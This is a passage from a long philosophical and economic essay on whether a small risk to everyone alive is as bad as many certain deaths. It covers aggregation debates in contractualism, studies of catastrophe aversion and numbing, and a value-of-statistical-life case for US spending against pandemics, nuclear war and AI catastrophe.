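If extinction has a badness of 1, a 1-in-1,000 chance of it has an expected badness of 0.001. The certain death of 8 million people has a badness of about 0.002, so the risk is still half as bad as those deaths, whereas proportionality implies that the two are equally bad. A stronger aversion to inequality, using a cube instead of the square, would reduce the ratio from a half to a third.

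The view also implies that, with the squared formula and 8 billion people, the death of the last survivor would be about one sixteen-billionth as bad as the first death. The last survivor loses as much as anyone else did, and it seems wrong to discount that loss because nobody is left to be better off. The defence survives in the sense that a committed egalitarian can accept this implication without contradiction, but few people would want to.

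Bereavement is a more ordinary reason to prefer a common fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four will die and a 75% chance that none will. Schelling thought they should fly together, and many families would agree. But flying together avoids the grief of survivors, which is a further harm on top of the deaths. When nobody is left to grieve, the absence of that harm brings the total badness back down towards proportionality with the number of deaths, but gives no reason to think it falls below that.

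### What people choose

Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In their terms, a person choosing between two risks with the same expected number of deaths is catastrophe averse if they prefer the one whose possible death toll varies less, and catastrophe accepting if they prefer the one whose toll varies more. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to acceptance, three point to aversion and three are mixed.

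In one study of the London Underground, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. In another study, 22 senior French officials showed strong aversion to large accidents, though their responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. People also showed aversion in a study of nuclear power, but acceptance in a study of road accidents. From the road study, Rheinberger estimated an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths. With that exponent, the 1-in-1,000 risk would be about a third as bad as 8 million certain deaths. But the road study described between one and six deaths a year, and the same exponent may not hold for billions.

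Even studies of the same choice have produced opposite results. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested Keeney's conflict. They asked 118 people whether it is better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain, or for all 100 to run independent risks of 1 in 100, which brings a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of the 118, 100 approved of the certain death. When Keller and Sarin (1988) repeated the question in *Equity in Social Risk*, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

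Keller and Sarin also asked about a scarce serum for 100 islanders. Giving everyone a low dose would leave each person with a 10% risk of death, while giving the 50 northerners a double dose would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. Ten deaths are expected either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. People almost always preferred the option they called fairer, so their choices may be better evidence of their views on fairness than of how bad they think large tolls are.

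People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the choice was between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, 78% took the gamble. When the same options were described as saving 200 people for certain or having a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% took the certain option. James Druckman later described the options in terms of both deaths and lives saved, and 43% took the certain option. All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they are weak evidence of what people would think about a global catastrophe.

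### Numbness to large numbers

Psychologists have a more general explanation for why large death tolls move us so little. We notice a candle in a dark room but not in a bright one, and Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues suspected that we similarly respond less to additional deaths when the toll is already high. They called this psychophysical numbing.

In their first study, 54 students compared aid programmes, two of which would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The students rated each against unrelated job and transport programmes on a scale from −6 to +6. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20, although most students knew that both would save the same number of people. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14%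 chose the larger camp.

In the second study, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent it to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% who wrongly believed the plane would save more people in the small camps.

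In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The 28% who gave the same number each time had a median answer of 100. But when the researchers listed the treatments side by side with the number of lives each would save, most students gave the highest rank to the one that would save the most.

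Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They reproduced the second study's result in both attempts, but found the opposite of the first study's result in all three, with people preferring to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp. So numbing occurs in some settings and reverses in others, depending on how people make the comparison.

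*Valuing life* (Slovic 2024) describes cases in which concern falls as numbers rise. In an Israeli experiment, people gave much more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the sum needed was $300,000 in both cases. The illness of eight children is no less bad than the illness of one, and Slovic treats such results as failures to respond as we should. He gives two models of how we ought to value lives, one in which the badness grows in proportion to the number of deaths and another in which it grows faster than that when a whole group or species is close to extinction.

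Judgements like these can still be evidence in ethics, because ethics has to start from what people believe. They are better evidence when people stand by them after reflection, and many of the students did not. In the first study, the 22 students who said that neither camp was better still rated the smaller camp higher on average, though with so few people the difference could be chance. Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, argues that we learn to tell small death tolls apart because we see them often, and are less sensitive to differences between large ones because they are rare. His model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in Britain than in a country used to mass deaths, but it would be odd if the victims' lives were worth more for that reason.

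An earlier experiment on wars, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe, shows how unreliable such responses would be as a measure of badness. When people judged the size of a war from its total deaths, their answers fitted an exponent of 0.32. When they saw the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99. If the exponent of 0.32 measured how bad deaths are, killing all 8 billion people would be about as bad as 1,500 separate deaths. With 0.99, it would be about as bad as 6.4 billion.

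## May small risks and small costs to many people be added together?

The figure of 8 million expected deaths is a sum of 8 billion small risks. Someone can believe that every death counts equally and still object to this sum, because in other cases adding up small risks or costs leads to conclusions that few people accept.

### Small harms against a large one

In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician called Jones is getting very painful shocks from exposed wires in the transmitter room of a television station. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will annoy millions of viewers. With enough viewers, the annoyance would add up to more than Jones's pain. Scanlon thought you should free Jones anyway, and most people agree.

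Scanlon's contractualism explains why you must free Jones. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. As Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* explains, people may reject a principle only because of what it would do to them, and they may not add their objections together. Jones can object to a principle of helping the most people, because it would leave him in agony. A viewer can object to a principle of preventing serious harm even when doing so inconveniences many people, but he would lose only fifteen minutes of football. No viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's.

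Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a similar example in which a life is at stake. A bystander sees an unconscious man on a railway track and can pull a lever to stop a driverless train, which will make all the passengers somewhat late. Curran thinks that the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are. She accepts that the delays might be worse in total than the man's death, but argues that it would still be wrong to let him die. This is more modest than claiming that no number of delays could be worse than a death, which she finds implausible. Someone who agrees with her could accept that a 1-in-1,000 risk to everyone is as bad as 8 million deaths, and still deny that we ought to deal with it first.

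Curran gives two reasons for not adding up the delays. First, nobody experiences their sum, so a complaint about it would belong to nobody. Taurek thought something close to this about headaches. Second, weighing a delay against a man's life seems disrespectful to him, as if we had not understood what he stands to lose.

On a fully non-aggregative view, we may never add different people's claims together. We compare claims one pair at a time and help whoever has the strongest. But Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that we could then never prioritize saving a million people from a broken left leg over saving one person from two broken legs. Many philosophers prefer limited aggregation, which lets us add lesser claims together against a greater one only if each is serious enough compared with it. Saving ten people from quadriplegia may then outweigh saving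 one person from death, but curing any number of headaches cannot.

In the most popular version, by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, each person has a claim as strong as the harm they would suffer. We discard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We then add up the remaining claims, weighted by strength, and choose the option that satisfies the largest total.

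Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak by asking how much priority people may give their own interests, which he takes to be some but not unlimited. You may keep your legs rather than give them up to save a stranger's life, but you may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. So the loss of legs is relevant to a death, but a headache is not. Curran turns this into what she calls the Sacrifice Test, under which a claim is relevant to another person's greater claim only if you would be permitted to protect yourself from the lesser harm instead of saving the other person from the greater one.

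One problem that Horton (2021) finds with limited aggregation is that it can rank options in a circle. Suppose we can save one person's life, save 1,000 people's legs, or spare 100 million people a broken finger. Lost legs are relevant to a life, and 1,000 people's legs outweigh it. Broken fingers, let us say, are relevant to lost legs, and 100 million of them outweigh 1,000 people's legs. But broken fingers are not relevant to a life. So we should choose the legs over the life, the fingers over the legs, and the life over the fingers.

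Voorhoeve's rule does give an answer when all three options are open. The broken fingers are now weighed against a death, so we disregard them and save the legs. But if we can no longer save the life, the fingers count again and we should prevent the broken fingers instead. Our choice between legs and fingers therefore depends on a life that we would not save in either case, which is strange. People who accept limited aggregation tolerate this because they think leaving Jones on the wires would be stranger.

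### Claims against a risk

Jones is certain to suffer, and the viewers are certain to miss part of the match. A possible catastrophe brings only a chance of harm, so we need to know how strong a claim a chance gives someone. We can judge this ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by the claims of whoever would suffer the harm in each possible outcome, even if we cannot yet say who that will be.

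The ex ante and ex post views can lead to opposite conclusions, as Curran shows in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. Suppose a disease will kill exactly one of a million people, but nobody can tell which. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone nauseous, and for each person the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Ex ante, all million people have a complaint against the pill, and nobody has one against going without it. Ex post, one person will die without the pill, and that person's claim outweighs any single case of nausea.

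Public health officials face a related conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, which is the subject of the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox". John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many such cases, though perhaps not all.

### Ten patients or a country

In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can afford only one of two projects. He can treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it, or he can fund research to make AI safer. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance that an AI catastrophe will kill them all, and the research would halve this chance. In expectation, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment, but it would improve each citizen's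 chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million.

Ex ante, each patient would gain a near-certain rescue, and each citizen a 1-in-2-million chance of rescue. If we never add claims together, any one of the patients has priority over all the citizens. On limited aggregation, the answer depends on whether the citizens' claims are relevant, and Curran uses the Sacrifice Test to argue that they are not. Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a road with poor visibility, and nobody else can help. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a vehicle will kill him, but it would be wrong not to cross. Since Harry is not permitted to put such a small risk to himself ahead of the child's life, Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a near-certain one.

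The ex post view would look more favourable to the research if each citizen ran a separate one-in-a-million risk. Arthur could then expect about 100 deaths without the research and 50 with it, and he could tell the patients that he was leaving them to die in order to save about 50 other people. But the citizens' risks are linked, so either all 100 million die or none do, and Arthur can be almost certain that the research will save nobody.

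Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million possible deaths according to how unlikely the research is to prevent it. The 100 million claims are then as weak as they were ex ante, so the patients again have priority, with or without limited aggregation. Curran accepts that she treats linked risks differently from separate ones even when the expected number of deaths is the same. She thinks an average has no moral importance in itself, and that what we can say to the patients depends on what we actually expect to happen.

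Someone might object that Curran discounts the claims too early. The citizens would lose their lives, just as the patients would, so we could first accept their claims as relevant and then discount them for probability. The total would then be 50 deaths against ten. Curran replies that this order would forbid far too much. Suppose a new flight path would save many travellers time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If we decide relevance before considering probability, the islander's possible death makes the travellers' convenience irrelevant, and we would never be permitted to open the route. This is a good objection to that procedure, but we might let a small risk of death count against a certain death without letting it cancel every lesser benefit.

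Curran's target is longtermism. Our influence on the distant future is so uncertain that we can usually improve each future person's chances only very slightly, even if the danger is large. She concludes that sceptics about aggregation should refuse most longtermist projects when they could help people with strong claims instead. But she admits that this conflict may count against the scepticism. It seems to her that a plausible theory should require the bystander to stop the train and at least permit us to deal with catastrophes, and she suspects that no consistent theory can do both.

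### Bednets, missiles and vaccines

In an essay for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply a similar argument to people now alive. They adopt the ex ante view and compare work against extinction with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that provides bednets. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either the danger to Amy or the danger to the 200. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation and helping Amy would save half a life, but they conclude that Amy's claim probably comes first, because it is much stronger than anyone else's. They then argue that bednets improve some people's chances of survival far more than work against extinction improves anybody's.

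The Sacrifice Test suggests a different answer about Amy. Few of us think a person must accept a 1% chance of dying to remove a stranger's 50% chance, so the claims of the 200 may well be relevant to Amy's.

The argument about bednets also depends heavily on the figures. A donor does not know which children the nets will save, and most of the children who receive one would have survived anyway. Suppose a net lowers a child's chance of dying by 3 in 1,000. The child's claim is only three times as strong as that of someone whose chance of dying in a catastrophe falls by 1 in 1,000. Rethink Priorities uses a smaller figure, assuming that work against extinction reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000. It concedes that such work would come first, even for a contractualist, if the danger to people now alive were great enough and we could reduce it by enough. It doubts that most people think AI, the risk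 for which this concession matters most, meets those conditions.

A more basic objection is that the ex ante view gives too little weight to people we cannot identify. Suppose one missile is about to kill a man alone in a field, another is about to kill 1,000 people somewhere in the world's large cities, and we can stop only one missile. The ex ante view implies that we should save the man, because he is sure to die without our help, while each city dweller has only a small chance of being among the 1,000.

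Francis makes the numbers more extreme. A lottery will kill one trillion people out of a quintillion unless we stop it, but stopping it will cause a man called Ted to lose a hand. Each of the quintillion has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which is presumably too small to count against the certain loss of a hand. But it is very hard to believe that we should save Ted's hand rather than stop the lottery.

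The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view by pointing to what we would lose without it. In one example, a vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would have a one-in-a-million chance of killing each child who receives it. Some children will almost certainly die. On the ex post view, one death outweighs any single case of the disease, so the programme looks wrong.

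But as Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Frick starts with one child. If the vaccine is worth the risk for that child, we should give it. Adding a second child in the same position does not change this, because the two are not competing for anything, and the same is true of every child after that. Steuwer adds that the ex post view could forbid California's government to accept a small risk for all its residents while allowing every county to accept the same risk for its own, because a death is likely somewhere in the state but unlikely in any one county.

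Frick thinks that fairness to each person favours the man in the field, but that we also have reasons to do people good, which can outweigh fairness. He therefore does not conclude that we should let the 1,000 city dwellers die. Francis replies that these reasons need limits too, or they would require us to cure a large enough number of headaches rather than save a life. If we can work out when it is right to add up such reasons, we have already answered the question that the ex ante view was supposed to answer.

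Steuwer distinguishes people whose fate is already settled from people whose fate is still a matter of chance. In one of his examples, the government can stop a deadly comet in two ways. One would cost a man in Florida, Bob Johnson, his leg. The other would send a dust cloud over 40 million Californians and kill the one person who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but the dust would be certain to kill them, so Steuwer thinks they have a full claim against death and Bob should lose his leg. In a second version, a giant roulette wheel replaces the dust and would kill one Californian at random by dropping a ball on them. Before the wheel spins, each Californian has only a 1-in-40-million chance of dying, and Steuwer thinks we may spin it to save Bob's leg.

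By the same reasoning, we should stop the missile that threatens the cities if its target is already fixed, because its 1,000 victims are doomed even if we don't know who they are. If its victims will be determined at random, the man in the field has the stronger claim. Steuwer accepts limited aggregation, which weakens this bias when the individual risks are large. He also allows us to override individual claims to avoid a moral catastrophe, just as most people who believe in rights already allow rights to be overridden. He gives no figure for how many unidentified victims would justify this.

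In another of his examples, which is much more like extinction, the government could save Bob's leg by releasing a gas that has a 1-in-40-million chance of killing everyone in California. The expected number of deaths is one, as it was with the wheel. But because all Californians would share the same fate, judging ex ante or ex post makes no difference here. Each of them has a 1-in-40-million chance of dying, and so does "the worst-off Californian", whoever that turns out to be. Steuwer argues that the ex post view must therefore permit the gas, unless its supporters are willing to add up tiny claims, which they refused to do for the football viewers. So adopting the ex post view is not a way to take catastrophes more seriously.

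Francis thinks we should add up tiny claims when each person's life is at stake. In his main example, we can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a 1-in-10,000 risk that 8 million New Yorkers will all die, which would save 800 people in expectation. He argues that the New Yorkers' claims are relevant and that we should protect them. Steuwer objects to counting such tiny risks of death. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and one of them needs an ambulance that has a minute chance of running somebody over. If that chance is always relevant, we have to save the other person because of it alone, and it seems a poor reason for deciding who lives.

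### When everyone alive is in danger

Curran's example gives each citizen a very small benefit. A programme that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would raise every living person's chance of survival by 1 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times as much.

We can apply the Sacrifice Test to that figure. According to Francis, Americans suffer roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips. The 1-in-2-million chance in Curran's example is therefore about the risk of five trips, and Harry should certainly accept that risk to save a choking child. A 1-in-1,000 chance is about the risk of 10,000 trips, or two a day for almost 14 years. Accepting that much risk at once for a stranger would be admirable, but many people would say that Harry may refuse.

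If he may refuse, a 1-in-1,000 risk of death passes the test. This does not prove that the risk is relevant to a certain death, because Curran presents the test as a necessary condition for relevance, and there may be others. But her argument from tiny risks no longer applies. If the claims are relevant, the number of people who have them matters. In the United States alone, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent about 330,000 expected deaths, and a rival use of the money would have to save more people than that to outweigh it.

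Someone who rejects all aggregation would still put saving one dying patient ahead of giving everybody else a 1-in-1,000 better chance of survival. Curran's example shows how hard this is to accept. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government can either protect the city or pay for an expensive treatment that will save one patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation and give each resident a 1-in-2,000 better chance of survival, half of what each person gains from the extinction programme. It seems that governments should protect people from dangers like this one, even if some patients go without treatment. Yet a contractualist apparently has to choose treating Donald, on both the ex ante and ex post versions of the view.

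Curran suggests that a contractualist could defend a whole programme of disaster prevention even if no single project is likely to save anyone. A government that protected 6,000 such cities, each with its own volcano, would have about a 95% chance of saving at least one. It could then justify the programme ex post, by the claims of people it expects to save. Curran admits that this covers only programmes that are almost sure to succeed, unless we also allow some aggregation. Another difficulty is that a useless project could be justified by including it in a good programme.

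This defence is hard to apply to extinction, because there is only one humanity to protect. If the total chance of extinction were 10%, even a programme that eliminated the risk would have a 90% chance of saving nobody. Curran also proposes looking further ahead, since a volcano that is unlikely to erupt soon is much more likely to erupt eventually. But many of the people saved would then be people not yet born, whom the present-people case leaves out.

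Steuwer's distinction might help with some dangers. If an asteroid is already on course to hit the Earth, everyone alive will die unless we deflect it, and each of us has as strong a claim as Donald. If it is going to miss, nobody has a claim. We do not know which is true, and it is hard to say whether a claim that is either very strong or nonexistent should count as weak.

Governments seldom have to choose between preventing a catastrophe and saving one known patient. Much of their other safety spending also brings small benefits to unidentified people. Suppose the alternative to the extinction programme is a set of road barriers that would lower each driver's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Someone who compares people one pair at a time should choose the extinction programme, because it reduces each person's risk by a hundred times as much as the barriers would reduce any driver's.

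### What each person pays

The restrictions on adding apply to costs as well. Shulman and Thornley discuss a $400 billion programme for the United States (*What would a government pay to protect people now alive?*), which comes to about $121 per American a year over ten years. Nobody loses $400 billion, just as nobody in Scanlon's example suffers all the viewers' annoyance. If we may not weigh the viewers' combined annoyance against Jones's pain, we may not weigh the sum of millions of $121 losses against people's deaths.

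A contractualist may not need to weigh one person's claim against another's here. If the programme lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the average American pays a total of about $1,210 to improve their chance of survival by 1 in 1,000. At $7 million for a statistical life, the figure Posner used for Americans, that improvement is worth $7,000. Most taxpayers therefore benefit on balance, as the children do from Frick's vaccine, and the government can justify the programme to each of them separately. People with a year to live gain very little, and people with high incomes pay more than the average, but they have only a modest complaint as long as the tax is modest for those who pay it.

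This reasoning may require too much spending. A patient with a rare disease might need a $1 billion treatment to survive, which would cost about $3 per American. If we may not add up the $3 losses, we have to pay for the treatment, and then for the next patient who needs one. Treating forty such patients a year would cost each American $121, the same as the programme against extinction, and the government would have to keep going until the taxes became a serious burden on somebody. Fried (2012) argues more generally in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles which really avoid aggregation work only in a handful of odd cases, and would rule out all action if we extended them to ordinary conduct that puts other people at some risk.

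People who accept the restrictions despite these problems have reason to object to some ways of paying for prevention, but not to modest taxes. If a government takes the money from treatment for patients who will die without it, those patients can complain, and citing the expected number of deaths may not answer their complaint. If the government instead taxes each citizen another $121 a year, the patients keep their treatment. A patient whose treatment the health budget never covered could still ask why the new money wasn't spent on that treatment first. But this is again the demand for billion-dollar treatments, and it applies equally to spending on roads and schools.

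## What would a government pay to protect people now alive?

Governments already decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. When the US Department of Transportation considers a new rule about car brakes, its analysts estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent, multiply that number by a standard dollar value per death, and compare the total with the rule's cost. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes. They find that the benefits to Americans now alive would justify a $400 billion programme, even on assumptions deliberately less favourable to it than they think accurate.

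### The value of a statistical life

The standard measure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which Posner also used. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, their VSL is $10 million, because together they would pay that much to prevent one death on average.

Economists use people's choices and survey answers to estimate what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. US agencies rely mainly on wage studies, which compare workers who are alike in education, experience and so on but whose jobs differ in danger. If the more dangerous job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year, the workers are accepting about $10 million per expected death. Purchases of smoke alarms, bike helmets and airbags give similar evidence. European agencies tend to use surveys in which people say what they would pay for a given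 reduction in risk. Wages reflect real choices, but workers may misjudge the danger, and people who take risky jobs may mind risk less than others. Surveys can cover any risk, but respondents do not have to pay the amounts they state.

Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) vary a good deal. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, cite one study of used cars with and without airbags that put it at $9–11 million, one of married couples' jobs that put it at $9–13 million, and one of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist that put it at $3–4 million. Martin and Pindyck take seven times a person's lifetime consumption as a typical VSL.

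A VSL of $10 million does not mean that a person would pay $10 million to escape certain death, which few people could do. Nor is it a measure of anyone's moral worth. It is a rate of exchange between money and small changes in risk, and EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, applies it to "marginal changes in relatively small risks". Martin and Pindyck write the rate as a formula:

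VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) u′(w) + p v′(w)]

Here w is a person's wealth and p is their chance of dying. The value of that wealth is u if they live and v if they die and leave it to others, while u′ and v′ are the value of one more dollar in each case. The numerator is what the person loses by dying, and the denominator is what they lose, on average, by giving up a dollar. Richer people have a higher VSL because they have more to lose by dying and miss each dollar less. People who will probably die soon also do, because they are unlikely to need the money.

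### Current US figures and rules

The Department of Transportation's regularly updated *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.8 million for 2021, the year Shulman and Thornley use. It rises with prices and real incomes.

Cost-benefit analysis also discounts later benefits, partly because people could invest the money in the meantime. At 7% a year, $1 grows to $1.97 in ten years, so a benefit of $1.97 received then is worth $1 today. At that rate, preventing a death ten years from now counts for about half as much as preventing one today. At 3% it counts for about three-quarters as much, and at 2% for slightly more than four-fifths.

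The official discount rates have changed twice since 2023. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 instructed agencies to analyse regulations at both 3% and 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced it with a version that set a default rate of 2% and recommended a global point of view (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to reinstate the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). In April the office's director restored the 1992 text of Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes and has a default rate of 7% (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). That circular matters more here because Shulman and Thornley propose a spending programme.

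Joseph Cordes, an economist who reviewed the draft of the 2023 circular for the government, thought a 7% discount rate was too high but 2% might be too low. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) suggests a default of about 3%. He also notes that the 2003 circular asks agencies to focus on benefits to citizens and residents of the United States and to report foreign benefits separately. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, so their calculation fits the restored 2003 rules.

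In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its limits on fine particles and ozone. It had previously valued a statistical life at around $11.7 million, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life*. The agency's reason was that dollar estimates suggested more certainty than the evidence supported. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the change has less legal effect than many critics feared, because the Clean Air Act largely requires the EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against such benefits. But the same reasoning would rule out a programme against catastrophes, whose benefits are much less certain than those of cleaner air. An agency that left out uncertain benefits would count the programme's $400 billion cost and no benefits.

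### The package and the calculation

Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. Most of the money would go to biological threats. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years for work such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. Ten years at that rate would cost $176.4 billion. A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. Strengthening the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention would cost another $80 million a year.

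The nuclear measures are mostly diplomatic. They include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, giving international inspectors more capacity, and keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. Shulman and Thornley expect these to cost no more than $10 billion over the decade. They allow up to $10 billion more for research on making AI systems do what people intend, understanding how the systems work, and setting rules for developing them safely. The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to "less than $400 billion".

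They then assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people, and world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. So if one happens and everyone is equally exposed, each American's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
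|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 5/9 × 0.1 points | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounting at 7% for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

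This saves fewer than the 330,000 lives that the same cut in extinction risk would save, because four in nine people are assumed to survive.

Several of these choices lower the ratio of benefits to costs. The $7 million is the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% is the highest official discount rate. The calculation also assumes that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets no benefit until the end of the decade. If the costs and benefits were both spread evenly over the ten years, discounting would reduce them by the same proportion, and the benefits would be 3.2 times the costs instead of 1.6 times.

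The last step, which removes the benefits to people not yet born, is also cautious. Shulman and Thornley estimate that 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025. Young children have the most years to lose, so counting years gives those born after 2025 a large share. Counting people instead of years gives a larger share to those alive in 2025. About 93.5% of them should still be living in 2035, which would make their part of the benefit about $604 billion.

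Shulman and Thornley think it more reasonable to assume a risk reduction of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%. The package's benefit is then about $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times its cost. If 80% of the benefit again goes to Americans already alive, the ratio for them is about 16. The larger risk reduction multiplies the benefit by five, and the higher VSL and lower discount rate together multiply it by about two and a half.

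### The number that is a judgement

Most of the inputs come from budgets, official guidance or population statistics, but the 0.1-point figure is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. To make it plausible, they ask us to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about our own in 2025, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe within ten years in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment makes the figure easier to understand but isn't evidence for it.

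We can compare the cut with the risk it is meant to reduce. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% risk of global catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. (*How small or uncertain can the probability be?* covers how far to trust such estimates.) At that rate, about 18 or 19 of their 1,000 imagined worlds would have a catastrophe this decade, and the package would have to prevent one of them. At their preferred figure of 0.5 points, it would prevent five, more than a quarter of the total.

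We can also work backwards from the cost to find the smallest reduction that would justify $400 billion.

| VSL and discount rate | Break-even cut, counting all Americans | Break-even cut, counting only those alive in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million, 7% | 0.062 points | 0.077 points |
| $11.8 million, 3% | 0.025 points | 0.031 points |
| $14.2 million, 7% | 0.031 points | 0.038 points |

On the harshest assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.077 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300, is enough to justify the programme to people now alive. That is about 4% of the estimated risk for the decade. With the department's current VSL and the same 7% rate, half that cut would be enough, although the programme's costs have presumably also risen since 2023. Using the soldiers' VSL of $3.5 million would reverse the result, because at a 7% rate a cut of 0.1 percentage points would be worth only $323 billion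 to all Americans.

A package of precautions can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even if some of its parts would fail on their own. Preparations for pandemics take about $300 billion of the $320 billion, but the pandemic estimate is the smallest of the three that make up the 17%. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 3% over the century, or about 0.3% per decade. Even eliminating that risk would not achieve the 0.5-point reduction in Shulman and Thornley's preferred calculation. They say the risk of a pandemic killing 5 billion people must be higher than Ord's figure, since humanity could recover from many such pandemics. But unless that risk is much higher, much of the benefit in their preferred calculation has to come from the $20 billion for nuclear war and AI.

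The cheap measures therefore need to reduce the risk by much less to be worth funding. On the harshest assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. But the money might not reduce the risk at all. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures, and a treaty that makes war more likely would not be worth funding at any price.

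They have a separate argument for the pandemic measures, the expensive part, that needs no estimate of the risk of unprecedented disasters. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, so the risk is around 1% a year. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' cost of roughly $30 billion. The margin is thin, but the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed number has since passed 1.2 million. I find this the most convincing part of their case, because we know how much damage such a pandemic does and roughly how often one happens.

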